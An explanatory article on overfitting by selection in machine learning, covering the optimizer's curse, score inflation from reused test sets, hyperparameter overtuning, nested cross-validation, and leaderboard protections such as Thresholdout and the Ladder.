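# Overfitting by selection in machine learning: model choice, reused test sets and leaderboards

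## Why the best score in a set is usually too high

Overfitting by selection occurs when people score many machine learning models on the same finite set of examples and keep the one that scores best. Every score depends partly on luck, because a different set of examples would have produced a slightly different score. Choosing the highest score favors lucky models as well as good ones. The winning score therefore tends to overstate how well the winner will do on new data, and the winner may not be the best model tested. Decision analysts face the same problem when they rank projects by estimated value, and they call the overstatement the optimizer's curse.

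### Training, validation and test data

A machine learning model learns from a set of examples called the training set. To train a model that classifies photographs, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels that people have attached to the photographs. Some of that match can be memorization, so a score on the training set is a poor guide to how well the model will classify new photographs. Practitioners therefore keep some data out of training to use as a test set. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* summarizes the convention in two rules: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

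Most projects need two portions of held-out data. Training depends on hyperparameters, which are settings fixed beforehand, such as the learning rate (how large a step the algorithm takes at each adjustment). Nobody knows the best settings in advance, so practitioners train a model under each of several settings and compare the scores on a validation set. This is called model selection, and *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) treats it as a separate task from evaluating a single model. Practitioners then evaluate the chosen model on a test set, which ideally nobody touches until the choice is final. Both the validation set and the test set are called holdout sets.

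Where data are scarce, k-fold cross-validation makes them go further. The practitioner cuts the data into k equal parts, often five or ten, and trains the model k times, each time leaving out a different part and scoring the model on it. The average of the k scores is the model's cross-validation score. It is still a noisy estimate, and choosing the best of many such averages raises the same difficulty as choosing the best of many validation scores. (Nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection procedure inside every outer training fold, is one answer.)

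All these scores estimate a model's true performance, which is its expected score on fresh data from the same source as the test data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. If a model would answer a fraction p of that population correctly, its score on n independently drawn questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true accuracy of 80% and 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points, and about one score in three will differ from the true accuracy by more than that.

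### The optimizer's curse

Such a score is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many possible test sets. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this property does not hold after selection. If every option's estimate is unbiased and a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, that option's true value is, on average, at most its estimate.

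Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes one line. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option with the highest true value. Then

estimate(c) − true(c) ≥ estimate(c) − true(b) ≥ estimate(b) − true(b).

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than c. Option b does not depend on the noise, so its error averages zero over all possible noise. The chosen option's error is never less than b's, so its average must be zero or more. That average is exactly zero only if b has the highest estimate every time.

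Smith and Winkler give an example with three options whose true values are all zero. The estimates of those values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option should expect its true value to fall 0.85 standard deviations below its estimate, even though none of the three estimates is biased.

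Three equal options are close to a worst case. The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest, because that option usually wins on merit. Smith and Winkler first overstated how much it weakens because of an error in their simulation. According to their 2007 correction, spacing the three true values one standard deviation apart lowers the expected disappointment to 0.54, not 0.22. At that spacing, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

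### Twenty models on one test set

Suppose a team has 20 models, each with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and scores them on 1,000 items with independent errors. The best score is then the maximum of 20 independent draws. The chance that k such draws all fall below a value v is F(v)^k, where F(v) is the chance that a single draw does, and the average maximum follows by integration. *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics* (Teichroew, 1956) lists the results for up to 20 normal draws. For 20 draws, the average maximum is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The standard error here is 1.26 points, so the best score averages about 82.4%, 2.4 points above the true accuracy of every model.

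Real candidates differ in skill as well as luck. If their true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation of their scores is √(1² + 1.26²), or 1.61 points, and the best score averages about 83.0%. On average, skill accounts for 38% of that 3-point lead, which is its share of the variance, 1/(1 + 1.6). The chosen model's true accuracy therefore averages 81.2%, compared with 81.9% for the most accurate of the 20 models.

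These three figures give two separate losses. Score inflation is the selected model's reported score minus its true performance, here about 1.8 points. Selection regret is the best model's true performance minus the selected model's, here about 0.7 points. In the first version of the example, inflation was larger, at 2.4 points, and regret was zero because there was no better model to choose.

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, make the same distinction under other names ("selection-induced bias" and over-fitting in selection) and show that the two can differ greatly in size. They simulated data sets of 100 points and compared up to 100 simple regression models, at most one of which contained a useful predictor. With 100 candidates and a weak predictor, the winner's cross-validation score was far too optimistic,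 yet the winner predicted new data almost as well as the best candidate. The reverse can happen too. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, point out that a good choice does not require unbiased scores, because a bias that raises every model's score equally does not change the ranking, while noise can.

The top scorer is still the best bet when all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the models. Gelman (2026), in a post titled *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the problem is the over-optimistic estimate, not the decision to pick the top scorer.

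### The number of models, the size of the test and shared errors

For models of equal accuracy, the inflation is the expected maximum times the standard error. It grows slowly with the number of models and is inversely proportional to the square root of the test size. At a true accuracy of 80%, with independent errors, the average inflation in percentage points is as follows.

| Models compared | 250 items | 1,000 items | 4,000 items |
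|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

A common approximation for the expected maximum of k draws, √(2 ln k), captures its slow growth but is too high for small sets. Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 for four candidates instead of the correct 1.03.

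If the models differ in skill, a wider search also finds better models, but their true accuracy rises more slowly than the winning score. In the second version of the example, going from 20 to 100 models raises the average winning score from 83.0% to 84.0%, but the winner's true accuracy only from 81.2% to 81.6%. With 20 models, using 4,000 test items instead of 1,000 reduces inflation from about 1.8 points to 0.6 and regret from 0.7 to 0.3.

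In Hu and Tang's experiments, language models rewrote their own task instructions. A model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best-scoring one if it beat the original. The program kept 72 rewrites in the first round, when no earlier decision had used the scoring items. Their measured gain exceeded their gain on separate data by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. A statistical model of selection under normal noise had predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. These predictions were close only on average and missed by several points in individual settings.

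The table assumes independent errors, so it overstates the inflation when all the models answer the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises every score together, and a shift shared by all the models does not affect which one wins. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) derives the exact reduction in inflation when every pair of errors has the same correlation r. It splits each error into a part common to all the models and a part specific to each model, with the specific part scaled by √(1 − r). The common part averages zero whichever model wins, so the inflation among equally good models is multiplied by √(1 − r).

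Different models' results seem to be substantially correlated in practice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of language models on many tests and found that the variance of the difference between two models' results is usually about the same as the variance of one model's results. For two equally noisy models, that implies a correlation of about 0.5. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, examined 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph-labeling benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.6.

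At r = 0.5, the inflation in the best score among 20 equally accurate models falls from 2.4 points to 1.7. If the models' true accuracies vary by 1 point, inflation falls from about 1.8 points to 1.1 and regret falls from 0.7 to 0.5, because shared errors do not change the ranking. An easy draw of questions still makes all 20 scores too high, and comparing them will not reveal this.

### Shrinking the winning score

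Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates as the noisy things they are and combine them with prior expectations. The analyst first writes down a prior, a probability distribution for the true accuracies that seem plausible before any scoring, and then updates it on the scores by Bayes' rule. If the prior and the independent errors are all normal, the updated estimate (the posterior mean) is

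prior mean + w × (score − prior mean), with w = s²/(s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true accuracies and e the standard error of a score. This pulls, or shrinks, each score toward the prior mean, and noisier scores move further.

In the second version of the example, w is 0.38, so a winning score of 83.0% becomes 80 + 0.38 × 3.0, or 81.2%. This matches the average true accuracy of the chosen model because the posterior mean already takes all the scores into account. The scores determine which model won, so learning the winner adds no information that could make the estimate too high.

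Shrinkage corrects the inflation but leaves the regret at 0.7 points, because pulling equally noisy scores toward the same center never changes their order. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others. Under the same prior, a score of 84% on 200 items shrinks to 80.4%, while a score of 83% on 1,000 items shrinks to 81.2% and so ranks higher.

Ben-Haim questions where the prior comes from. An analyst who believed that true accuracies vary by 3 points instead of 1 would shrink the 83.0% only to 82.6%, leaving most of the inflation in place. An analyst who believed they vary by half a point would shrink it to 80.4% and underestimate the model's accuracy.

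The scores themselves can help estimate the size of the correction. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) scored six language models on the same 1,497 questions. The models' accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%, and the difference between two models had a standard error of about 1.3 points. The six accuracies vary more than this noise would explain, and the excess suggests that the true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. That makes w about 0.78 and lowers the estimate of the winner's accuracy from 29.1% to roughly 28.5%. The correction is uncertain because six scores give only a rough estimate of the spread.

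Hu and Tang estimated the spread from the scores in a similar way. With 16 items, the winners' measured advantage over their own batch was on average 5.0 points too high before shrinking and within 0.6 points of the truth afterward. They also found that a normal prior shrinks too little when the true effects have heavy tails. Theirs did, because an occasional rewrite was catastrophic. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) proves that shrinking the winner's score without regard to the others can correct too much or too little, depending on how the options are correlated.

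### A guarantee for models fixed in advance

A different approach needs no prior and bounds the error of every score at once. For a single model that someone fixes before seeing the test data, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score misses the true performance by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k models misses by that much is no larger than the sum of the k separate chances, a step known as the union bound. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state the result as 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to an allowed failure probability d and solving for ε gives

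ε = √(ln(2k/d)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − d, all k scores, including the winner's, are within ε of their true values. Regret, the gap in true performance between the best model and the chosen one, is then at most 2ε, because the chosen model can be overrated by at most ε and the best one underrated by at most ε.

For 1,000 items and a 5% failure probability, ε is 4.3 points for one model, 5.8 for 20 and 7.3 for 1,000. It depends on the number of models only through the logarithm, so one test set can be used for a very large number of comparisons. The margins are wide because the formula holds for any accuracy and any correlation among the models, and calculations for particular cases can be tighter. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the formula covers about 550 models at a margin of one point. Mania and colleagues use exact binomial probabilities for models with 75.6% accuracy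 and get 257,397. Accounting for the models' similarity makes that number about four times larger.

All of these guarantees require that the models not depend on the holdout data. A grid of hyperparameter settings meets this condition if the team writes it down before scoring anything and trains every model on other data, even if the team then picks the winner. The condition fails when someone designs a model after seeing how earlier models scored. Those scores contain information about the particular items in the holdout set, so under this adaptive reuse the new model's score can be biased, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

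## Overfitting while choosing a model and its settings

A hyperparameter search scores many settings on the same validation data, so the winning score is usually too high for the same reason as in the 20-model example. Many search programs also use earlier scores to choose which setting to try next. This fits the settings to the validation data much as training fits a model to the training set, and it can cause overfitting in much the same way. Cawley and Talbot showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) that the resulting loss in performance is often as large as the difference between learning algorithms.

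### Bias and variance of the selection criterion

The selection criterion is the score that a search tries to improve, such as a cross-validation score. For a setting θ, let G(θ) be the true performance and g(θ) the criterion's value on one finite sample. The expected squared error of the criterion splits into two parts:

E[(g(θ) − G(θ))²] = (E[g(θ)] − G(θ))² + E[(g(θ) − E[g(θ)])²].

The first part, the squared bias, measures how far the criterion's average over many samples is from the truth. The second, the variance, measures how much the criterion changes from one sample to another. A search has only one sample, so if the variance is high, some settings will score well on it by chance, and a thorough search will find them. A bias shared by all the settings does not affect which one is chosen.

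Cawley and Talbot conclude that a biased criterion with low variance can lead to better choices than an unbiased, noisy one. Suppose one setting has a true accuracy of 82% and another 80%. With an unbiased criterion, the measured difference averages 2 points. If its standard deviation is 3 points, the better setting scores higher 75% of the time. A second criterion underestimates the better setting by an average of 5 points and the other by 4, so the measured difference averages 1 point. If its standard deviation is also 1 point, the better setting scores higher 84% of the time.

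To study the effect of variance, Cawley and Talbot used artificial data, for which they could compute the true error. The points came from four overlapping clusters, two for each class. The classifier, kernel ridge regression, labels a new point by comparing it with the training examples. Its two hyperparameters set how quickly similarity fades with distance and how strongly a complicated fit is penalized. Cawley and Talbot kept one training set of 256 points and drew 100 validation sets of 64 points each. Averaged over these sets, the validation error closely matched the true error at every setting, so it was nearly unbiased. Yet the chosen settings varied widely from one validation set to another, and the resulting models ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With validation sets of 256 points, the chosen settings lay much closer to the best one.

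In a second experiment, the researchers drew 1,000 samples of 64 points and, for each, adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validation error. That error kept falling. The true error fell at first, but after about 30 to 40 steps it began to rise slowly on average, because further adjustments fitted accidental features of the sample.

### Few hyperparameters against many

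The same thing happened on real data. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version used one scale for the distance between examples, while the flexible version used a separate scale for each input feature. On "heart", a medical dataset with 13 features and 170 training examples, the flexible version required tuning 14 hyperparameters instead of 2.

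The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, in which all the scales are equal, so its best possible setting cannot be worse. On "heart", however, its average test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. Yet the flexible version scored better on the selection criterion, averaging 37.0 against 42.6 for the simple one (lower is better). This criterion was the sum of squared errors in leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time.

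The simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the 13 datasets. The flexible version was significantly better on only one, "image", which had 1,300 training examples. The problem also arose without cross-validation. When the researchers tuned a different classifier, a Gaussian process, by maximizing a Bayesian measure of fit, the flexible version again did worse on "heart", with an error of 19.8% against 16.7%.

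### Choosing settings outside or inside the evaluation

Overfitting in the search also distorts the reported error if the data used for tuning are also used in the evaluation. Under what Cawley and Talbot call an external protocol, researchers choose the settings once using all the data, perhaps in a preliminary study. They then run cross-validation with those settings fixed, so each fold's test examples have already influenced the settings. Under an internal protocol, researchers choose the settings again in every fold, using only that fold's training data.

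With the simple kernel, the external protocol gave a lower error than the internal one on all 13 datasets. The difference was statistically significant on 11 of them, even though the search tuned only two hyperparameters. On "breast cancer" the error was 26.3% under the external protocol and 27.5% under the internal one. For comparison, three different classifiers evaluated without this bias had errors on that dataset within about 0.2 percentage points of one another.

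Such a bias would distort comparisons between algorithms if it were larger for some than for others. Cawley and Talbot tested this with a shortcut common in published work on these datasets, which come with up to 100 ready-made divisions into training and test data. Researchers tuned the settings on only the first five divisions and used the median values for all of them. On "heart", the shortcut lowered the error of kernel ridge regression by 1.0 points but that of the Gaussian process by only 0.3. With internal selection, kernel ridge regression, the Gaussian process and a third classifier were statistically indistinguishable. When only kernel ridge regression used the shortcut, it appeared significantly better than the other two.

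Part of this advantage arose because some examples used for tuning reappeared in later test sets. But the shortcut also lowered the error on artificial data with no overlap, because the median of five noisy choices is usually better than a single choice. The shortcut therefore helps most where the selection criterion is noisiest, and it can hide the weakness of an unreliable tuning method.

### Nested cross-validation

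Nested cross-validation is an internal protocol that uses cross-validation to make the choice within each fold. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings, it works as follows.

1. Divide the data into five outer parts and set one aside.
2. On the remaining four parts, run five-fold cross-validation for each of the 20 settings and pick the setting with the best average score. This takes 100 fits.
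3. Train a model with that setting on all four parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other outer parts set aside, and average the five outer scores.

The whole procedure takes 5 × 5 × 20 = 500 fits plus 5 refits. An ordinary search with five-fold cross-validation takes 100 fits. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2021) calls this ordinary search flat cross-validation.

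*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces this old idea to the statistician Mervyn Stone, who called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) used artificial data whose two classes had identical distributions, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The tuned classifier's cross-validation error was too optimistic, and they recommended nested cross-validation as an almost unbiased alternative.

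Nested cross-validation scores a whole procedure, including its search for settings, rather than one finished model. Each outer fold may choose a different setting, so the average of the five scores may not belong to any single setting. To get a model for use, the practitioner normally runs the flat search on all the data and trains with the winning setting. They would have run that same search without nested cross-validation, so nesting gives a less biased score but does not improve the choice of settings.

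Nested cross-validation could still improve the choice between algorithms, if flat cross-validation overstates the performance of some more than others. Wainer and Cawley tested whether this justifies the extra computation. They compared 12 classification algorithms on 115 two-class datasets, splitting each dataset in half six times. They picked an algorithm on one half, once by flat and once by nested cross-validation, and measured how well each pick did on the other half. The two methods picked the same algorithm 62% of the time, and 71% of the time when choosing among three leading algorithms. When the picks differed, the difference in their accuracy was typically smaller than the error of the nested estimate. Wainer and Cawley concluded that flat cross-validation chooses equally well for most practical purposes.

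This objection concerns only the choice of algorithm, and the winner's flat score is still too high. It also depends on the algorithms tested, which had one to three hyperparameters each. Wainer and Cawley are less confident about algorithms with very different numbers of hyperparameters, and they cite the flexible kernel as a warning. They also don't recommend flat scores to scientists who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. Gradient boosting, which had three hyperparameters, ranked first on average by flat scores but third by nested ones.

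### How often a search goes too far

To choose settings better, practitioners need a less noisy criterion or a more limited search. Cawley and Talbot suggest adapting the usual defenses against overfitting in training: regularization (adding a penalty to the criterion that discourages extreme settings), stopping the search early, and averaging over several models or settings instead of keeping only the one that scores best. Practitioners can also tune fewer hyperparameters.

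Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often ordinary searches need such defenses. The leader in a search is the setting with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the current leader's true error minus the lowest true error of any leader so far. It is zero if the search has never replaced a leader with one that has a higher true error.

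To compare overtuning across tasks, the researchers divide it by the largest improvement any leader made on the first setting. Suppose the first setting has a true error of 20%, a later leader 15% and the final leader 16%. Overtuning is then 1 point and the largest improvement was 5 points, so the ratio is 0.2. If the final leader had an error of 21%, the ratio would be 1.2. The researchers call overtuning severe when the ratio exceeds 1, which means the search ended with a worse setting than it started with.

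They reanalyzed searches from seven published studies, using scores on separate test sets to estimate true error. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and about 10% showed the severe form. These figures exclude the roughly 38.5% of all runs in which no leader improved the test score by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the ratio is unstable when the improvement is close to zero. Some of the excluded searches may have found only settings worse than those they started with, so the 10% figure is not the share of all searches that did harm.

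One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% had the severe form. To explain the difference, Schneider and colleagues analyzed 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times, instead of using a single validation set, lowered the odds of overtuning by about 38%. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 lowered them by about 47%. Both changes also reduced score inflation and selection regret. The odds of overtuning were about five times higher for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, than for a regularized linear model.

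Early stopping helped less. In tests with one search program, it reduced the size of overtuning by about a quarter when overtuning occurred. It can also miss a better setting.

Searches that use earlier scores to choose the next setting were not clearly worse than random ones. Two such programs overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the amount of overtuning was about a quarter smaller. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) also found little overfitting in searches of up to 200 steps, with validation and test results improving together.

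A search that overtunes can still do much better than no tuning. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, a search passes over a setting with an error of 20% and ends with one of 22%. It has overtuned by 2 percentage points, but the untuned model has an error of 35%.

### Tuning directly on the test set

These searches kept a separate test set for the final measurement. Published work does not always do so, partly because some benchmark organizers withhold the official test labels, and researchers then use the validation data both to choose settings and to measure the final score. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how this affects scores. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight model designs on each of five benchmarks: CIFAR-10 (small photographs), MNIST-1D (simplified digit signals), and the language tasks RTE, MRPC and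 CoLA.

For each design, the researchers made 30 runs, each with a new random split of the data and 30 randomly chosen settings. In each run, they picked one model by its validation score and another by its test score, then compared the two models' test scores. The validation and test sets were the same size and drawn the same way, so the two picks should be equally good on average. The average gap between their test scores is therefore the amount by which tuning on the test set inflates the score. The ranges below cover the eight designs on each benchmark.

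| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation (points) | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 48% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.2–0.9 | 0.8–1.0 | 20% |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.0–1.6 | 1.2–1.4 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.7–1.6 | 1.8–2.5 | 41% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.3–2.8 | 1.8–2.7 | 26% |

The inflation was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark, but this is a weak finding because the model with the best test score can never score below the other pick. The size of the inflation is more informative, and in 35 of the 40 combinations it was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Many runs had no gap, nearly always because the same setting scored best on both sets.

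Rankings hardly changed when every design was tuned on the test set. They were identical on three benchmarks, and one pair of neighboring designs swapped places on each of the other two. But these rankings use averages over 30 runs, which removes much of the noise. A typical leaderboard entry is a single result, so its rank is less stable.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should report test-set tuning and that the field should treat it as normal. Their results support reporting it even for small searches. On three of the five benchmarks, the second-best design would have overtaken the best if it alone had been tuned on the test set. On MRPC, its score would have risen from 86.0% to 87.1%, passing the leader's 86.2%. Readers can compare scores fairly only if they know which ones were tuned this way.

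The case for treating tuning on the test set as normal depends more on the budget of 30 settings. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected maximum of 1,000 independent draws is about 1.6 times that of 30. If inflation on RTE grew in the same proportion, a team that tried 1,000 settings would score 0.7 to 1.6 points higher than a team that tried 30, even if its model were no better. Researchers who disclose test-set tuning should therefore also say how many settings they tried.

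Fregonara and colleagues repeated one experiment with 100 settings. The two picks coincided in 53% of runs, close to the 57% in the original experiment, and they took this as a sign that the size of the search matters little. But they also enlarged the validation and test sets from about 736 examples to 10,000 each. Larger sets make the two picks agree more often, which could have masked the effect of a bigger search.

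Their searches were also random, so no setting depended on an earlier test score, and each experiment covered only one search. The researchers acknowledge that gaps could be larger with manual tuning, with a search guided by test scores, or when many teams use the same test set over several years.

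## Reusing a test set when each model depends on earlier scores

Adaptive reuse can inflate scores far more than choosing among models fixed in advance, because each score gives the team information about the hidden labels. Suppose a team submits answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and receives an exact score. If the team changes one answer and resubmits, the score rises or falls by 0.1 percentage points, and the team learns the correct answer to that question. After 1,001 submissions, the team knows every answer and can score 100% without training a model. The bound for models fixed in advance does not cover that perfect submission.

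### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

Competition organizers usually limit submissions and round the scores, which makes it harder to recover answers one at a time. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that still works with rounded scores, which Hardt calls "wacky boosting" (boosting combines many weak classifiers into a strong one). In the simplest case, the hidden labels are random coin flips. The attacker does the following.

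1. Submit k random lists of answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the kept lists, and submit the result.

With n questions, the score of a random list has a standard error of 1/(2√n), and the kept lists beat 50% by about 0.4/√n on average. For 1,000 questions that is 1.3 points, so a kept list has, on average, a 51.3% chance of being right about any given question. A majority vote over hundreds of such lists is right much more often than any one of them. As long as k is well below n, the final score is roughly 50% plus 23 × √(k/n) points.

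With 1,000 questions, 100 random lists therefore bring the final score to about 57%, and 1,000 lists bring it to about 71%. Picking the best of the random lists would give an average of 54% and 55%, respectively. The true accuracy of the final list is still 50%, because the scores contain no information about other questions.

Rounding the scores stops the attack only if the rounding is coarse. Blum and Hardt show that the attack needs scores accurate to within 1/√n, about 3 points here. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, too finely to stop the attack on any test set of up to 10 billion examples.

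The bound for fixed models still applies to this attack if it covers every list the attacker might submit. The attacker either keeps or drops each of the k random lists, so there are 2^k possible final lists, all fixed before any scoring. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of models, and the logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, so the guaranteed margin grows as √(k/n), the same rate as the attack.

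### Limiting what the answers reveal

The safest remedy is to score every new model on fresh data, but the amount of data then grows in proportion to the number of models. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, proposed a cheaper one based on differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. A differentially private algorithm adds random noise to its answers, so that replacing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any answer. Formally, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example, and any set O of possible outputs, the algorithm M satisfies

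Pr[M(S) in O] ≤ exp(a) × Pr[M(S′) in O] + b,

where a and b are small numbers.

This protects a holdout set because anything computed from private answers is also private. If a developer sees the holdout set only through such answers, the developer's next model hardly depends on any single holdout example, so it cannot do much better on those examples than on new ones. When b = 0, for example, replacing one holdout example with a fresh one changes the probability that the developer arrives at any particular model by a factor of at most exp(a). The model's average chance of being right about a holdout example is therefore at most exp(a) times its average chance of being right about a new one. If a is 0.02 and the true accuracy averages 50%, the holdout score can average at most about 51%.

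That argument covers only averages. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues also bound individual results in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. When b = 0, the chance that a model's average score on the holdout set differs from its true performance by more than a is at most 6·exp(−a²n). This bound is somewhat weaker than Hoeffding's inequality, but it applies to a model chosen after seeing earlier answers.

Exact averages give no protection, but noise adds error, so the organizer has to balance protection against accuracy. An algorithm that always returns the same number reveals nothing about the test set, but it is useless. Dwork and colleagues compared how much data different approaches need to answer m queries to within a given error, where a query is a request for an average, such as a model's accuracy.

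| Queries | Answers | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Exact averages | Order log m |
| Adaptive | Exact averages | Order m |
| Adaptive | Averages with added noise | About √m |

The noisy method needs about ten times as much data to answer a hundred times as many queries, ignoring a logarithmic factor. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) later tightened the analysis and gave the best bounds known at the time.

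A test set of n examples can support roughly n² noisy answers. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) and *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no computationally efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive queries. Dwork and colleagues have a method that answers nearly exponentially many, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the data. The hardness results assume an adversary who knows the true data distribution, so they do not show that ordinary developers' queries would be this hard to answer accurately.

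### Thresholdout

A developer already has a score on the training set and mainly wants to know whether it is misleading, which often doesn't require an accurate answer to every query. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues built the Thresholdout algorithm around this idea in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The developer can use the training set freely but can query the holdout set only through the algorithm. The organizer chooses a threshold, a noise level and a budget, and Thresholdout then works as follows.

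1. Add random noise to the threshold.
2. For each query, compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. Add fresh noise to the threshold and compare it with the difference between the two averages.
4. If the difference is no larger than the noisy threshold, return the training average.
5. If the difference is larger, return the holdout average plus noise, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold in step 1.
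6. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model scores 82% on the training set and 80% on the holdout set, the developer will usually get 82% back and learn only that the two scores are close. If a model scores 95% on the training set and 80% on the holdout set, the developer will get back a score near 80%, such as 80.3%, and use up one unit of the budget.

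The budget therefore limits how many times the developer can overfit the training set, but not the total number of queries. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, so a holdout set of n examples can in principle support exponentially many queries, provided that the number that overfit the training set grows more slowly than n².

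But the constants in the proof are very large. For 1,000 queries, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 10 points and a 5% failure probability, the formula requires about 17 million holdout examples. For 1,000 models fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 530. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiments used a lower threshold and less noise.

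The main experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both. Of these, the analyst took up to 500 with the strongest training correlations and combined their votes to predict each label.

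With an ordinary holdout set, this classifier's reported accuracy was over 63% on both the training and the holdout data. The cause is the same as in wacky boosting, with each variable corresponding to a random submission. But this analyst was following a common procedure and even checked each variable on held-out data. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the variables and score the final classifier.

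When the analyst checked the variables through Thresholdout instead, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout set. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, the size of the threshold, because Thresholdout returns the training score when that score is close to the holdout score. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 variables were weakly related to the label, and the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier. These results show that the method can work with far less data than the proof requires, but they come from one kind of analyst and from artificial data.

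### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt argue that a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best model so far. In their Ladder algorithm, the organizer sets a step size. If a submission's error on the holdout set is lower than the current best by more than one step, the algorithm rounds the new error to the nearest multiple of the step and releases it as the new best. Otherwise, it returns the old best again.

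If the best error so far is 0.200 and the step is 0.01, a submission with an error of 0.195 gets back a score of 0.200. A submission with an error of 0.188 gets back 0.19, which becomes the new best.

This works because the participant can receive relatively few different sequences of feedback. An error lies between 0 and 1, and each release lowers the best reported error by about a step or more, so a step of 0.01 allows only about 100 releases. The released values and the submissions that led to them determine everything the participant has seen. By Blum and Hardt's count, recording them takes at most about 1,900 bits for 1,000 submissions and 2,900 bits for a million. A leaderboard that reported every score, even rounded to the same step, could reveal almost 7 bits per submission, or nearly 7 million bits for a million.

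For any given participant, each history leads to one particular next model. The set of models that the participant could ever submit is therefore fixed before the scoring starts, and the bound for fixed models applies to the whole set. With smaller steps, the released scores are more precise but there are more possible histories. The best balance gives an error of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

for k submissions and n examples, whatever strategy the participant uses. The ordinary leaderboard's worst case is at least of order √(k/n), as wacky boosting shows. With 10,000 examples, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies that worst case by ten but the Ladder's bound by only about 1.1. The cube root has a cost, though. Halving the Ladder's error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for models fixed in advance.

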